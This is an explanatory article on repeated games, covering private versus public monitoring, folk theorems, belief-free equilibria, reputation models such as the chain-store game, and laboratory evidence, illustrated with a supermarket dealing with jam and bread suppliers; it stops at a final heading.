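# Private monitoring and separate reputations in repeated games with many partners

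## Repeated dealings, reputation and who sees what

A repeated game models a long-run relationship in which the same parties face the same choice period after period, and each can base its conduct on what it has learned of past conduct. Economists use such models to explain why people keep agreements that no court would enforce. *Lectures 5–6* (Wolitzky, 2024) lists collusion among firms and dealings between firms and their suppliers among the applications. One part of the theory concerns a party, here called the central player, that deals with many others at once. These others are called its partners, whether or not they chose to deal with it. How the central player treats each partner depends in large part on what the other partners can find out.

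In a hypothetical case, a supermarket chain buys jam from a small producer that sells almost nothing to anyone else. They negotiate in private, and once the season's fruit is in jars, the chain demands a fifth off the agreed price and four months to pay. In the same month, the chain buys bread through an open tender. It publishes the terms and pays the winning bakery in full within thirty days, and every bakery in the region can see that it did. The same managers run both dealings and are equally interested in profit. Apart from the courts, two risks could restrain the chain in the jam deal. The producer might refuse to supply it next year or deliver worse jam, or other suppliers might hear about its demands and change how they deal with it.

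### The gain now and the loss later

Game theorists usually start from the prisoner's dilemma. In each period the two sides choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect. For the chain, cooperating means paying the agreed price on time; for the producer, it means delivering jam of the agreed quality. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, uses the following payoffs, here with the chain's first in each cell:

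| | Producer cooperates | Producer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain cooperates** | 1, 1 | −ℓ, 1+g |
| **Chain defects** | 1+g, −ℓ | 0, 0 |

A player who defects on a cooperating partner gains an extra g, and the partner gets −ℓ, where g and ℓ are both positive. (A further condition, g < 1 + ℓ, ensures that the two cannot do better by taking turns cheating each other than by cooperating.) Defecting yields 1 + g rather than 1 if the partner cooperates, and 0 rather than −ℓ if the partner defects, so it is better whatever the partner does. If the two meet only once, both defect and both get 0.

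Repetition changes the calculation, because today's conduct can affect tomorrow's business. The single dealing that the parties repeat is the stage game, and the discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on the next period relative to this one. A low δ can reflect impatience, or doubt about whether there will be a next period at all. Suppose both sides follow a rule that theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until anybody defects, and after that defect for ever. A chain that keeps cooperating earns 1 + δ + δ² and so on, which sums to 1/(1−δ). If it defects today it gets 1 + g once and nothing afterwards. It has no reason to defect as long as 1/(1−δ) is at least 1 + g, which rearranges to

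g ≤ δ/(1−δ).

This is an incentive constraint. The left side is the immediate gain from misbehaving, and the right side is the future loss it causes.

If g = 2, a squeeze brings in three times the profit of an honest period, and the constraint requires δ to be at least two thirds. At δ = 0.7, honest dealing is worth 1/0.3, or about 3.33, compared with 3 for the squeeze, so the chain deals honestly. At δ = 0.6, honest dealing is worth only 2.5, so the chain squeezes. The producer's loss from a squeeze, ℓ, does not appear in the constraint because the chain loses only what the producer can withhold afterwards.

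A producer with no other customer may be able to withhold very little, and Wolitzky gives a more general form of the constraint that covers this:

d ≤ δ/(1−δ) × (v − vᴺ).

Here d is the largest gain available from one period of misconduct, v is the payoff per period while the understanding lasts, and vᴺ is the payoff per period once it has broken down. In the prisoner's dilemma above, v − vᴺ is 1. For the chain and the jam producer it may be far smaller, since the producer may have to go on delivering on bad terms, leaving the chain with most of what it had. At δ = 0.7, deterring a gain of 2 requires a difference of at least 0.86. If the chain stands to lose only half a unit per period, the right-hand side is about 1.17, which is less than 2, so the threat fails. Only the chain's other partners can then restrain it.

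The best-known general result on repeated games is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew of it in the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof. It says that if the players are patient enough and see everything, they can sustain almost any combination of payoffs that gives each of them more than the minimum it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 0, so steady cooperation qualifies, as do some very lopsided arrangements. With g at 2 and ℓ at 1.5, suppose that the producer always delivers good jam while the chain squeezes it in slightly fewer than two periods out of five. The chain then averages nearly 1.8 per period and the producer a little more than 0. A sufficiently patient pair can keep this up in equilibrium, because if the producer rebels, cooperation breaks down and it earns nothing. The theorem only establishes which outcomes are possible,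 and the one the parties reach depends on what they have come to expect of one another.

Under grim trigger, the required discount factor does not depend on the number of players. Wolitzky therefore sees no obvious reason why cooperation should be harder in a larger group when everyone observes everything. As he points out, that assumption about observation is already demanding for a handful of players, and it is hard to believe for a community.

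### Who sees what

Theorists sort repeated games by what the players observe. Under perfect monitoring, every player sees every action. Under public monitoring, all players see the same signal of past play, which may be accurate or noisy. In Wolitzky's example, firms each choose how much to produce and then see one market price, which depends on every firm's output and on random swings in demand. Under private monitoring, each player sees its own signal and does not know what the others saw. In his example of this, firms each set a price and then see only their own sales. A firm whose sales drop cannot tell whether a rival undercut it or demand fell, and its rivals do not know that its sales dropped.

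The difference between public and private monitoring matters because players must coordinate punishment. After a bad public signal, everyone knows it occurred and can start punishing at the same time. With private signals, players begin each period with different information, so one may punish while another, who noticed nothing wrong, mistakes the punishment for a new offence.

Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin extended the folk theorem in 1994 to noisy public signals, provided that the signals let players tell one party's misconduct from another's. Sugaya (2011) proved that the theorem also "generically" holds under private monitoring, even without communication between players, when each player has enough possible signals. Both results concern very patient players and do not establish what a player with a given, moderate δ will do. "Generically" also allows exceptions. One is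 a partner whose signals do not depend at all on how the central player treats others, as in the bakery's case.

A player may not know what another player did for two reasons, which are easy to confuse. The first is that the signal is noisy. When the bakery gets its money a fortnight late, it does not know whether the chain is testing it or a clerk was ill. The second is that the player was not there to observe the dealing. The jam producer and the bakery each know exactly how the chain treated them, but they know nothing of each other's dealings. Separate models cover this second case, in which a player sees an action either perfectly or not at all. Wolitzky draws the same contrast for large populations. When many players share one aggregate signal, such as a market price, society's information is too imprecise to support cooperation. When people meet in pairs and see only their own partner's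 action, the information is accurate but scattered across the population.

Noisy observations and absent observers need different remedies. More observations reduce noise, since ten late payments in a row are unlikely to all be the clerk's fault. But people who weren't there to observe learn nothing by waiting, so somebody has to tell them what happened.

Dealings are linked if every partner sees how the central player treats the others, and isolated if each partner sees only its own treatment. Most real dealings fall somewhere in between. The leak probability, q, is the chance that the other partners learn how one partner was treated, and it ranges from 0 for isolated dealings to 1 for linked ones. The supermarket chain faces a low q with the jam producer and a q close to 1 with the bakery, and it adjusts its conduct to each. Reputation segmentation means treating partners differently according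 to who will learn of it, so that each audience holds its own belief about the central player. Whether this benefits the central player depends on how low q is and on how the other partners would respond if they found out.

### Two meanings of reputation

How they would use it depends on what a reputation is. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, distinguish two meanings of the word in this literature. In the first, a reputation is a record of good conduct that a player maintains because a lapse would trigger punishment. Under grim trigger, the chain has a reputation for paying and loses it the first time it squeezes. Mailath and Samuelson call this the interpretive approach, because the word describes an equilibrium without adding anything to the mathematics. In the second, a reputation is others' belief about a player's hidden type. They think the player is probably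 an ordinary one that pursues its own interest but might be a commitment type, which always follows one fixed strategy, and they revise the odds as they watch it.

In one example, a firm serves a new customer in every period. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer chooses a customised or a standard product. High effort earns the firm 2 if the customer chooses the customised product and 0 if she chooses the standard one. Low effort earns it 3 and 1 respectively, so low effort always earns more within the period. The customised product gives the customer 3 if effort is high and 0 if it is low, while the standard product gives her 2 and 1. The customised product is therefore her best choice only if she thinks high effort is at least as likely as low effort. A patient firm can earn any average payoff between 1 and 2, depending on the equilibrium.

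In the model, a hundred periods of good service give customers no reason to trust the firm if everyone is sure that it is of the ordinary kind, because the game that starts in period 101 is identical to the game that started in period 1. If customers instead allow for even a small chance that the firm always works hard, they raise their estimate of that chance by a definite amount each time they expect low effort and get high effort, and eventually they order the customised product. No equilibrium then leaves a sufficiently patient firm with a payoff near 1.

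When a central player's secret treatment of one partner becomes known to another, the two meanings of reputation have different consequences. Suppose the bakery learns how the chain treated the jam supplier. If reputation is a record that triggers punishment, the news matters only if suppliers have an understanding that an offence against one is an offence against all. Without it, the bakery could know every detail and carry on as before, since its own dealings with the chain haven't changed. If reputation is a belief about type, the bakery needs no such understanding, because it has learned something about the chain and will protect itself accordingly. Even so, it may reason that the chain squeezes only suppliers who cannot leave, and that a bakery with twenty other customers has little to fear. How much one partner's experience changes another's beliefs depends on how alike the partners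 think they are.

A reputation for aggression can also be useful. In the chain-store game, as described in Wolitzky's *Lecture 9* (2024), an established firm faces a series of potential competitors. If a competitor enters and the incumbent starts a price war, both lose 1. If the incumbent gives way, it gets 0 and the newcomer makes a profit. If the competitor stays out, the incumbent earns an amount a, which is greater than 1. A price war costs the incumbent 1 compared with giving way, so it is worthwhile if it keeps out even the next competitor alone. The next competitor must know about the price war to be deterred by it, but the incumbent loses 1 either way.

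Publicity thus restrains a firm that wants its customers to expect good work but helps an incumbent that wants its rivals to expect a fight, because the onlookers protect themselves in different ways. A customer who expects poor work buys the standard product, and a bakery that expects late payment bids higher or sells elsewhere. Both responses hurt the central player. A competitor that expects a fight stays out of the market, as the incumbent wanted. The chain's suppliers include both kinds of onlooker. News of the squeeze might drive off the bakeries, but it might also persuade other producers who depend on the chain not to argue about prices. By keeping the squeeze quiet, the chain gives up the second effect to avoid the first. It would do better still if it could let the news reach only the dependent producers.

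### Keeping audiences apart

Sociologists described the separation of audiences before economists had models of reputation. In his 1957 work on the "role-set", Robert Merton observed that a single position brings a person into contact with several groups that expect different things. A schoolteacher, for example, has to deal with pupils, parents, colleagues, the head and the school board. Merton argued that such a position is workable partly because some of these groups can't see some of what the person does. In 1959 Erving Goffman used the term "audience segregation" for a performer's efforts to keep the people who see him in one part from seeing him in another. He mentions French Canadian priests who preferred to swim with people from outside their parish, and a furniture salesman who has to keep his customer out of earshot of a colleague, because the colleague is praising the suite that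 he is running down. Goffman also saw that separation is useful even when every audience gets the same performance, since each can then believe that no other gets so good a version of it. One of his cases resembles that of the jam producer. Attendants on a mental ward had to keep order without hitting the patients, and some would choke an unruly patient with a wet towel, which left no mark, so a visitor could see whether the ward was in order but not how the attendants had achieved it.

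## Noisy signals inside a single relationship

Suppose the supermarket chain and the jam producer deal only with each other, and each sees the other's conduct imperfectly. The chain's staff taste a few jars from every delivery. Good jam sometimes tastes bad because it stood in the sun at the depot, and poor jam sometimes passes. The producer sees only the date its money arrives, and the bank sometimes delays a payment the chain sent on time. Neither side knows what the other has seen. Let each signal be wrong with probability ε = 0.1, independently of the other, and let g = ℓ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. If both sides saw everything, cooperation would need a δ of only one third, well below the 0.9 assumed here.

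### Why nobody punishes a bad signal

Suppose both sides adopt grim trigger, so both are certain to cooperate in the first period. The chain then tastes bad jam. Since it is sure that the producer took care, it blames the depot. It also believes, with probability 0.9, that the producer received its money on time and means to carry on. If the chain now starts to defect, it gets 1.5 once, and the producer will very likely notice and end the relationship. With later periods discounted, punishing is therefore worth about 1.5 to the chain in total, while overlooking this one delivery and then returning to grim trigger is worth about 3.6. So the chain overlooks it. The producer can foresee this, so it has no reason to make good jam in the first period.

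A player who is certain that its partner cooperated must attribute a bad signal to error, however rare errors are. Jehiel and Samuelson (2023) conclude in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* that grim trigger has no counterpart under private monitoring, no matter how precise the monitoring is.

Public signals do not have this problem, even when they are just as noisy. If both sides read the same tasting report, they can start punishing together, and the best reply to a defector is to defect. The punishment works even if both are quite sure that the report is wrong, but it lowers payoffs. With a 10% error rate on each side, a false alarm ends cooperation in 19% of the periods in which both sides are still cooperating. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) calculate in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* that the average payoff per period falls from 1 to 0.369 at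 this δ and ε. Players can recover much of the loss by punishing only occasionally after a bad signal.

Hitoshi Matsushima turned the argument into a theorem in 1991. Suppose that the players' signals are independent, that the players do not randomise, and that each player always acts the same way when holding the same beliefs. Then the only equilibria repeat an equilibrium of the stage game in every period, which in the prisoner's dilemma means permanent defection. Theorists have since avoided this result by dropping one or another of its assumptions, or by letting the players talk.

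### Doubt, shared news and talk

Tadashi Sekiguchi found the first solution in 1997, and Sekiguchi (2000), in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, explains it step by step. Before the first period, each player privately chooses at random between grim trigger and always defecting, with odds that make the other player indifferent between the two. A bad signal could then also mean that the partner was a defector from the start.

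For very accurate signals and δ = 0.9, the required probability of a defector is 94%, because players this patient would try cooperation even when their partner is very likely to defect. A probability that high is useless for achieving cooperation. The players can lower it by splitting their relationship into ten interleaved games, one in periods 1, 11, 21 and so on, the next in periods 2, 12, 22 and so on, and keeping a separate history for each. Within each game the effective discount factor is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the required probability of a defector drops to about 7%.

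If signals are wrong once in a thousand times, a player who sees a bad signal in the first period is almost 99% sure that its partner is a defector, so it defects too. A bad signal after a long run of good ones is harder to interpret, because a defector would have produced bad signals much earlier. Two histories with a single error each can explain it. Either the player has just misread a partner that is still cooperating, or the partner misread the player one period earlier and has begun to punish. These are equally likely, so the player believes there is at least a one-half chance that cooperation has already broken down. That is far above 7%, so defecting is the better choice.

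V. Bhaskar and Ichiro Obara extended the construction to more general payoffs and to more than two players. Their result still requires almost perfect signals, and it shows only that players can get close to full cooperation, which is less than a folk theorem. The idea that a little doubt about a partner's character makes punishment credible is close to the use of commitment types in reputation models. In a population of strangers, nobody has to randomize if the right share of them are defectors.

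George Mailath and Stephen Morris instead dropped the assumption that signals are independent. Suppose the depot sends its tasting report to both sides, with an occasional copying error. A chain that reads "bad" is then nearly certain that the producer has also read "bad" and expects a punishment, so punishing is again the best reply. The two must still use a rule that depends only on the last few reports, so that old discrepancies between their copies stop affecting what they do. Under grim trigger, a single discrepancy could leave them in permanent disagreement.

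The third repair is to let the players tell each other what they saw. Olivier Compte proved folk theorems of this kind in 1998, as did Michihiro Kandori with Matsushima. Talk makes private signals public only if people report them honestly. The chain would hide a bad tasting if reporting it led to a damaging breakdown, and would invent one if it received the penalty. In these equilibria, therefore, a player's reports about others don't affect its own payoff. Kandori and Matsushima transfer future payoff between players, so that one player's penalty is another's gain and little total payoff is lost. Compte has the players save up their observations and judge many of them together, so an honest player rarely fails.

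Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Public Communication*, needs only a condition called individual full rank when players can communicate. Roughly, any change in a player's conduct, including a switch to a mix of several kinds of conduct, must change the odds of what others see. Members of some cartels communicate for much the same purpose by reporting their sales to one another. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, apply the Kandori–Matsushima theorem to firms that have agreed to disclose security breaches. Each firm would like to read the others' disclosures without disclosing its own breaches. Where no central body rates the disclosures, the firms can support the agreement by telling each other whether they believe the rest are complying.

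### Keeping the partner indifferent

All of these repairs deal with what players believe about each other's signals. Michele Piccione, and then Jeffrey Ely with Juuso Välimäki, found equilibria in which those beliefs do not matter. Each player sets its probability of cooperating so that the partner does equally well by cooperating and by defecting, whatever has happened before. The partner then doesn't need to guess what the other player saw, and it has no reluctance to punish, which was the obstacle under grim trigger.

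The chain and the producer can do this by remembering only their last signal. Take the producer's side. Let V(good) be its average payoff per period, with later periods discounted, when the chain's last tasting was good, and V(bad) the same when it was bad. By defecting, the producer gains g now, and it lowers the chance of a good tasting from 1−ε to ε. It is indifferent if

(1−δ)g = δ(1−2ε) × [V(good) − V(bad)].

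The factor 1−δ appears because one period makes up only that share of a discounted average. Now let the chain always cooperate after a good tasting, since anything less would lower the value of the relationship. If the producer cooperates as well,

V(good) = (1−δ) × 1 + δ × [(1−ε)V(good) + εV(bad)].

Collecting terms gives

V(good) = 1 − δε/(1−δ) × [V(good) − V(bad)],

and replacing the gap with its value from the first equation gives

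V(good) = 1 − εg/(1−2ε).

With ε = 0.1 and g = 0.5, the loss is 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625, so the relationship is worth 0.9375 instead of 1. The discount factor cancels out, so more patience would not reduce the loss. Raising ε to 0.25 would lower the value to 0.75.

The remaining step is to find how often the chain should cooperate after a bad tasting. Call that probability y. Because g equals ℓ, a cooperating partner is worth 1+g more than a defecting one whatever the producer itself does (1.5 against 0, or 1 against −0.5). The gap between V(good) and V(bad) is therefore (1−δ)(1−y)(1+g), and combining this with the indifference condition gives

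1 − y = g / [δ(1−2ε)(1+g)].

At δ = 0.9 the right side is 0.5/1.08, or about 0.463. So the chain cooperates with certainty after a good signal and with probability 0.537 after a bad one, and the producer does the same with its own signals. In the long run each cooperates in about 93% of periods. The probability of cooperating after a bad signal cannot be negative, so δ must be at least 0.417, compared with one third without noise.

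These two players never learn what the other saw, yet they do much better than the pair with public signals and a grim trigger because they forgive quickly. In *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ely and Välimäki (2000) prove that patient players with sufficiently accurate private signals can reach any payoffs above the guaranteed minimum in this way. The players may be able to do better than 0.9375 by other means. Kandori gives an example of a slightly looser kind of equilibrium, in which beliefs matter a little, that beats every belief-free one.

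There is good reason to doubt that real partners behave like this. The producer's incentives depend on the chain cooperating with probability 0.537 after a bad tasting, but the chain is indifferent, so it would earn just as much by cooperating with probability 0.6 or 1. Yuval Heller showed in 2017 that essentially no belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a population playing one can drift away from it. Theorists usually defend mixed strategies by attributing the randomising to small private differences in payoffs, but Jehiel and Samuelson note that this explanation is hard to apply here.

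### Poor signals and very patient players

The Ely–Välimäki theorem requires signals that are almost always right. For less accurate signals, Matsushima and Yuichi Yamamoto replaced the single period with a review phase of many periods. If a signal is wrong 40% of the time, the chain learns almost nothing from one tasting. Over 100 deliveries, a careful producer can expect about 60 good tastings and a careless one about 40. With a pass mark of 50, the careful producer fails only about 2% of reviews.

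Long reviews create a new incentive problem. A producer that knew it had already collected 50 good tastings could send poor goods for the rest of the review, and one that knew it was far behind would have no reason to try. Independent signals remove this problem because the producer's own signals reveal nothing about the chain's count. When signals are correlated, the producer may be able to infer something about the count from its own signals, in which case its best strategy changes during the review.

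*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) proves the two-player case of the general folk theorem described earlier. The result also covers correlated signals and needs no public lottery to coordinate the players. It holds unless the signal probabilities happen to satisfy certain exact equations. Its conditions concern how much information a player can get from many signals together, so a single signal may carry very little.

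Reviews of several hundred deliveries require patience, and a chain that expects to change suppliers in two years will not wait for them. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) derive an upper bound on the incentives that any equilibrium can provide, which depends on discounting, the precision of the signals and how much payoffs vary in the course of play. In *Repeated games with many players*, they find that cooperation in large groups is impossible when the signals carry too little information per person. A valuable relationship may therefore fail to protect a producer that can hardly tell whether the chain is squeezing it or the bank is slow.

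### Reputations that fade

In the reputation models, a firm gained from a small chance that it was the kind that always works hard. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proved that noise makes this gain temporary under fairly general conditions. Customers who see only noisy results eventually learn that an ordinary firm is not that kind, if its reputation is for conduct it would drop once they knew.

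Suppose that when the firm that serves a new customer in each period exerts high effort, the result is bad 10% of the time, and when it exerts low effort, the result is bad 90% of the time. Customers are 99% sure that the firm is the hard-working kind, and they expect an ordinary firm to shirk one time in five. An ordinary firm would produce bad results 26% of the time. After one bad result, Bayes' rule lowers the customers' confidence from 99% to about 97%, and they go on ordering the customised product. The firm can therefore earn the extra profit from low effort with almost no loss of reputation, whereas without noise a single lapse would have revealed that it was ordinary.

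But customers notice the lapses as they accumulate, because across a hundred customers the firm produces some 26 bad results where a hard-working one would produce about 10. If the firm never shirked, customers would become so sure of good service that a bad result would not change their minds, and the firm would again lose almost nothing by shirking. The reputation therefore cannot last. This is consistent with the earlier result that a patient firm profits from a reputation, because that result concerns the value of the whole future as seen from the start, and the decline may take a very long time. In 2007 Cripps and his co-authors showed that reputations also fade when the firm faces a single long-lived partner whose opinion of it is private, which is closer to the jam producer's position.

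This fading depends on customers remembering everything and on the firm's character never changing. Mehmet Ekmekci showed in 2011 that a rating system with a limited number of grades can sustain a reputation indefinitely if customers see only the current grade. The coarse grade keeps them from becoming too sure of the firm's character, so the next result always matters. With Olivier Gossner and Andrea Wilson, he also obtained lasting reputations by assuming that the firm may change hands without customers noticing, so they are never certain who they are dealing with. Limited memory can also let a firm exploit its reputation. In Qingmin Liu's model, customers must pay to look into the past, and an opportunistic firm behaves well until its last misdeed is further back than they will look, then cheats and repeats the cycle.

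### Private signals in the laboratory

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) examined whether people cooperate under private monitoring, where theorists have found cooperation hard to sustain. Students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with perfect, public or private monitoring and the same expected payoffs in each. According to the 2015 version, 206 people took part at New York University. Each game had a 0.1 probability of ending after every round, equivalent to a δ of 0.9, and players changed partners between games. In the noisy treatments, signals were wrong 10% of the time. The temptation to defect was mild, with g and ℓ both about 0.36. The cooperation rates in the first two rows come from the last four games, when the players had experience.

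| | Perfect | Public, noisy | Private, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation over all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a good signal | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

Cooperation was not visibly lower under private monitoring than under perfect monitoring. The 12-point gap in cooperation between private and public monitoring over all rounds was not statistically significant. Under private monitoring, partners made the same choice in 66% of cases, well above the rate expected if they had chosen independently.

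Lenient strategies, which do not always punish a first bad signal, were more common with noise, although the difference between private and perfect monitoring was not statistically significant. About a fifth of the players with private signals seemed to keep a running score between −2 and 2, adding a point for each good signal, subtracting one for each bad signal, and cooperating as long as the score was not negative. Aoyagi and colleagues found no evidence of this rule under perfect monitoring. Around 27% of the players with private signals always defected.

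The simple belief-free equilibrium described this behavior poorly. At these payoffs, it predicts that cooperation will be about 37 percentage points more likely after a good signal than after a bad one when signals are noisy, and 29 points when they are perfect. The observed gaps were 25 points for public signals, 30 for private and 35 for perfect. People reacted more strongly to more reliable signals, whereas the equilibrium requires a stronger reaction to less reliable ones, because they make a defector more likely to escape notice. Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama had found the same reversal when they compared more and less accurate private signals.

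It is less clear what people do instead. In a 2012 experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, where noise sometimes changed the players' actions, many players seemed to use variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. *It's Payback time*, a reanalysis of those data, attributes most of this apparent tit-for-tat play to a similar strategy that, unlike tit-for-tat, can be sustained in equilibrium.

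The New York result is encouraging for a partner with noisy information, but the conditions were favorable. The players knew the exact error rate, and after each game they saw the full history of choices and signals, so they could learn how often a bad signal had been a false alarm. A jam producer can't learn this way because it never gets to inspect the chain's books.

Jehiel and Samuelson offer one explanation of how people might cooperate without intricate strategies. In their model, players study a record of how other pairs behaved, which lists actions but not the private signals behind them. They group past situations only by whether anyone had already defected. In a small worked example, cooperation follows 5 times out of 8 when nobody had defected and 1 time out of 4 when somebody had. A player who applies these averages to its own partner concludes that defecting would sharply reduce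 the partner's cooperation. This reasoning is mistaken because the partner may not notice the defection. Under the right conditions, the mistake is enough to keep both players cooperating.

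## One strong player against many opponents

An incumbent firm that may face a new competitor in each of a hundred towns has more at stake in each town than a firm with only one opponent, provided that competitors elsewhere hear what happened. In the chain-store game, a price war costs the incumbent 1, and a town that no competitor enters earns it *a* > 1, so one price war pays for itself if it keeps the next competitor out. Reinhard Selten, who devised the game in 1978, showed that by strict logic a price war would not deter any later competitor.

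Suppose the hundred competitors arrive one after another, and each has seen everything that happened before. Nobody comes after the last one, so the incumbent has no reason to fight it, and it enters whatever has happened before. A price war against the ninety-ninth therefore cannot influence the hundredth, so the incumbent doesn't fight the ninety-ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier competitor, back to the first. By this logic, a competitor that had watched ninety price wars in a row would still expect the incumbent not to fight. Selten himself found this hard to believe and called it a paradox.

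### A small doubt and a long line of entrants

Two papers published together resolved the paradox by making the entrants slightly unsure about the incumbent. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) assumes a small chance that the incumbent gains from a price war, perhaps because it enjoys being tough. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) assumes a small chance that it follows a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing the market. The incumbent that gains from price wars and the one that always fights both serve as commitment types. An ordinary incumbent loses money in every price war, but it may fight early entrants so that later ones take it for one of these types.

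In Kreps and Wilson's model, an entrant gets b if the incumbent gives way, b − 1 if the incumbent fights, and 0 if the entrant stays out, where b is between 0 and 1. The expected payoff from entering is therefore b minus the probability of a fight, so the entrant stays out if that probability is above b.

Let p be the entrants' belief that the incumbent is a fighter. The last entrant knows that an ordinary incumbent would give way, so it stays out only if p is above b. If p is below b and two entrants remain, an ordinary incumbent may fight the first to deter the second. In equilibrium, it fights with the probability that makes the second entrant's belief after a fight exactly b, which leaves that entrant indifferent between entering and staying out. If an ordinary incumbent always fought, the second entrant would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway. If it never fought, a fight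 would convince the second entrant that the incumbent was a fighter, so an ordinary incumbent could lose 1 by fighting the first entrant and then gain a when the second stayed out.

A fighter always fights, so by Bayes' rule the belief after a fight is p divided by the total probability of a fight. That probability must then be p/b. The first of the two entrants stays out if p/b is above b, or in other words if p is above b². Repeating the argument for n remaining entrants gives the condition for staying out:

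p > bⁿ.

With b = 0.5 and p = 0.001, entrants stay out as long as ten or more remain, since 0.5¹⁰ is about 0.00098. When nine remain, the threshold is about 0.002, which is above p, so the next entrant comes in, expecting a fight with probability 0.26. A one-in-a-thousand doubt therefore keeps out the first 91 of a hundred entrants, and the incumbent earns 91a from them without fighting a price war. Milgrom and Roberts find that as the doubt shrinks towards zero, the chance that any predation occurs also shrinks to zero, but the chance that predation deters entry does not.

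If each entrant comes once and sees only its own contest, it compares 0.001 with 0.5 and enters. An ordinary incumbent gives way every time and earns nothing. Isolation has this effect only because each entrant plays only once. Kreps and Wilson show that a single rival with a hundred opportunities to enter behaves exactly like a hundred different rivals who see every contest, because it remembers its own earlier contests.

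The incumbent also needs some patience. With a = 2, an ordinary incumbent with a discount factor below one third gives in at the first entry. Deterrence can survive even if every entrant knows that the incumbent is ordinary, as long as the entrants are not sure that the others know it too. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with this observation.

A more serious objection is that the result depends on which commitment types are possible. Wolitzky, in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* (2024), points out that a small chance of an incumbent that always gives way would change nothing. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that, in a related class of games, the right choice of unlikely types can support almost any payoffs better than those of a one-off game. Fudenberg and Levine partly answer this objection in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games With a Patient Player*. They show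 that if the possible types include one that always takes the action the patient player would most like to commit to, that player earns close to what the commitment would bring. Their result assumes that each opponent plays once and sees all previous play.

Milgrom and Roberts cite suggestive evidence from government inquiries in Britain and the United States early in the twentieth century, which found that established shipping lines had used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers. They admit it is hard to tell whether the lines did this to deter later entrants. Their argument does not require the predator to recover its losses on the route where it fought, or even to drive the newcomer off that route.

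### Many rivals at once

An incumbent may have to fight several rivals at once, each with a reputation of its own. Kreps and Wilson also study a single rival that might be tough, meaning that it gains from entering even if the incumbent fights. An ordinary rival then has a reason to stay in and imitate a tough one. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side bears losses in the hope that the other will give up first.

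*Reputation in the Simultaneous Play of Multiple Opponents* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1987) models one incumbent facing several entrants at once. Each entrant competes only with the incumbent but sees all the contests. Adding entrants strengthens the incumbent's reputation under some conditions, much as it does when entrants arrive one after another, but has a very different effect under others.

One detail that could make this difference is whether a rival that has left can come back. Suppose that a = 2 and the incumbent is fighting thirty rivals at a cost of 30 per period. If leaving is final, the incumbent pays thirty times as much as it would against one rival for the chance to win thirty times as much, so the extra rivals make it no more willing to hold out. The markets it has already won also give it no reason to keep fighting, because they are safe whatever it does.

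Suppose the departed rivals return as soon as the incumbent gives way to anyone. Once more than ten rivals have left, the empty markets bring in over 20 per period and the remaining fights cost less than 20, so the incumbent makes a profit while fighting every remaining rival. Conceding to any of them would bring the departed rivals back and reduce its income to nothing. The ordinary rivals still fighting can work this out, so they leave. An incumbent with a single rival never reaches this position, because it has no other market to pay for the fight.

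### When isolation pays

Fudenberg and Kreps also show that an incumbent need not prefer linked contests to isolated ones, even when its reputation would dominate play in the linked contests. This holds whether the entrants come in sequence or all at once.

Tough entrants are enough to produce this result. Suppose that entrants come one at a time, once each, with a = 2. Four in five are ordinary, with b = 0.5, and the fifth enters even if it is certain of a fight. In Milgrom and Roberts's model too, some entrants may find a market so lucrative that they accept certain predation, and early in the game the incumbent fights them. An ordinary incumbent that still has many entrants to come then earns, on average per contest:

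| Entrants' initial belief that the incumbent is a fighter | Linked contests | Isolated contests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

In linked contests, the ordinary entrants stay out and the incumbent fights the tough ones, so it earns 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. In isolated contests with a belief of 0.001, everyone enters and the incumbent gives way. If the belief is 0.6 instead, the ordinary entrants stay out because it is above 0.5. The incumbent can then give way to the tough ones without the others finding out, and so avoid the cost of price wars.

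Linked contests therefore help an incumbent that entrants do not yet fear, while isolation helps one they already fear, because it can benefit from its reputation without having to fight to defend it. An incumbent would do well to win a few price wars publicly and then keep its later dealings private. Isolation is worth more to a feared incumbent when more entrants are tough. If two thirds of entrants are tough, an incumbent earns nothing on average from linked contests, but a feared one still earns about 0.67 per contest in isolation.

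Isolation can even benefit an honest player. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is reputation bad?*, characterise a class of games in which the ability to build a reputation harms the long-lived player. They start from Ely and Välimäki's example of a car mechanic. Some mechanics replace every engine, whether or not it needs replacing. An honest mechanic whose customers can see his past repairs becomes reluctant to replace even a worn-out engine, because he would look like a cheat. Motorists foresee this and stop coming. If each motorist knew nothing about earlier repairs, the honest mechanic could make whichever repair the car needed.

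### Fights with and without witnesses

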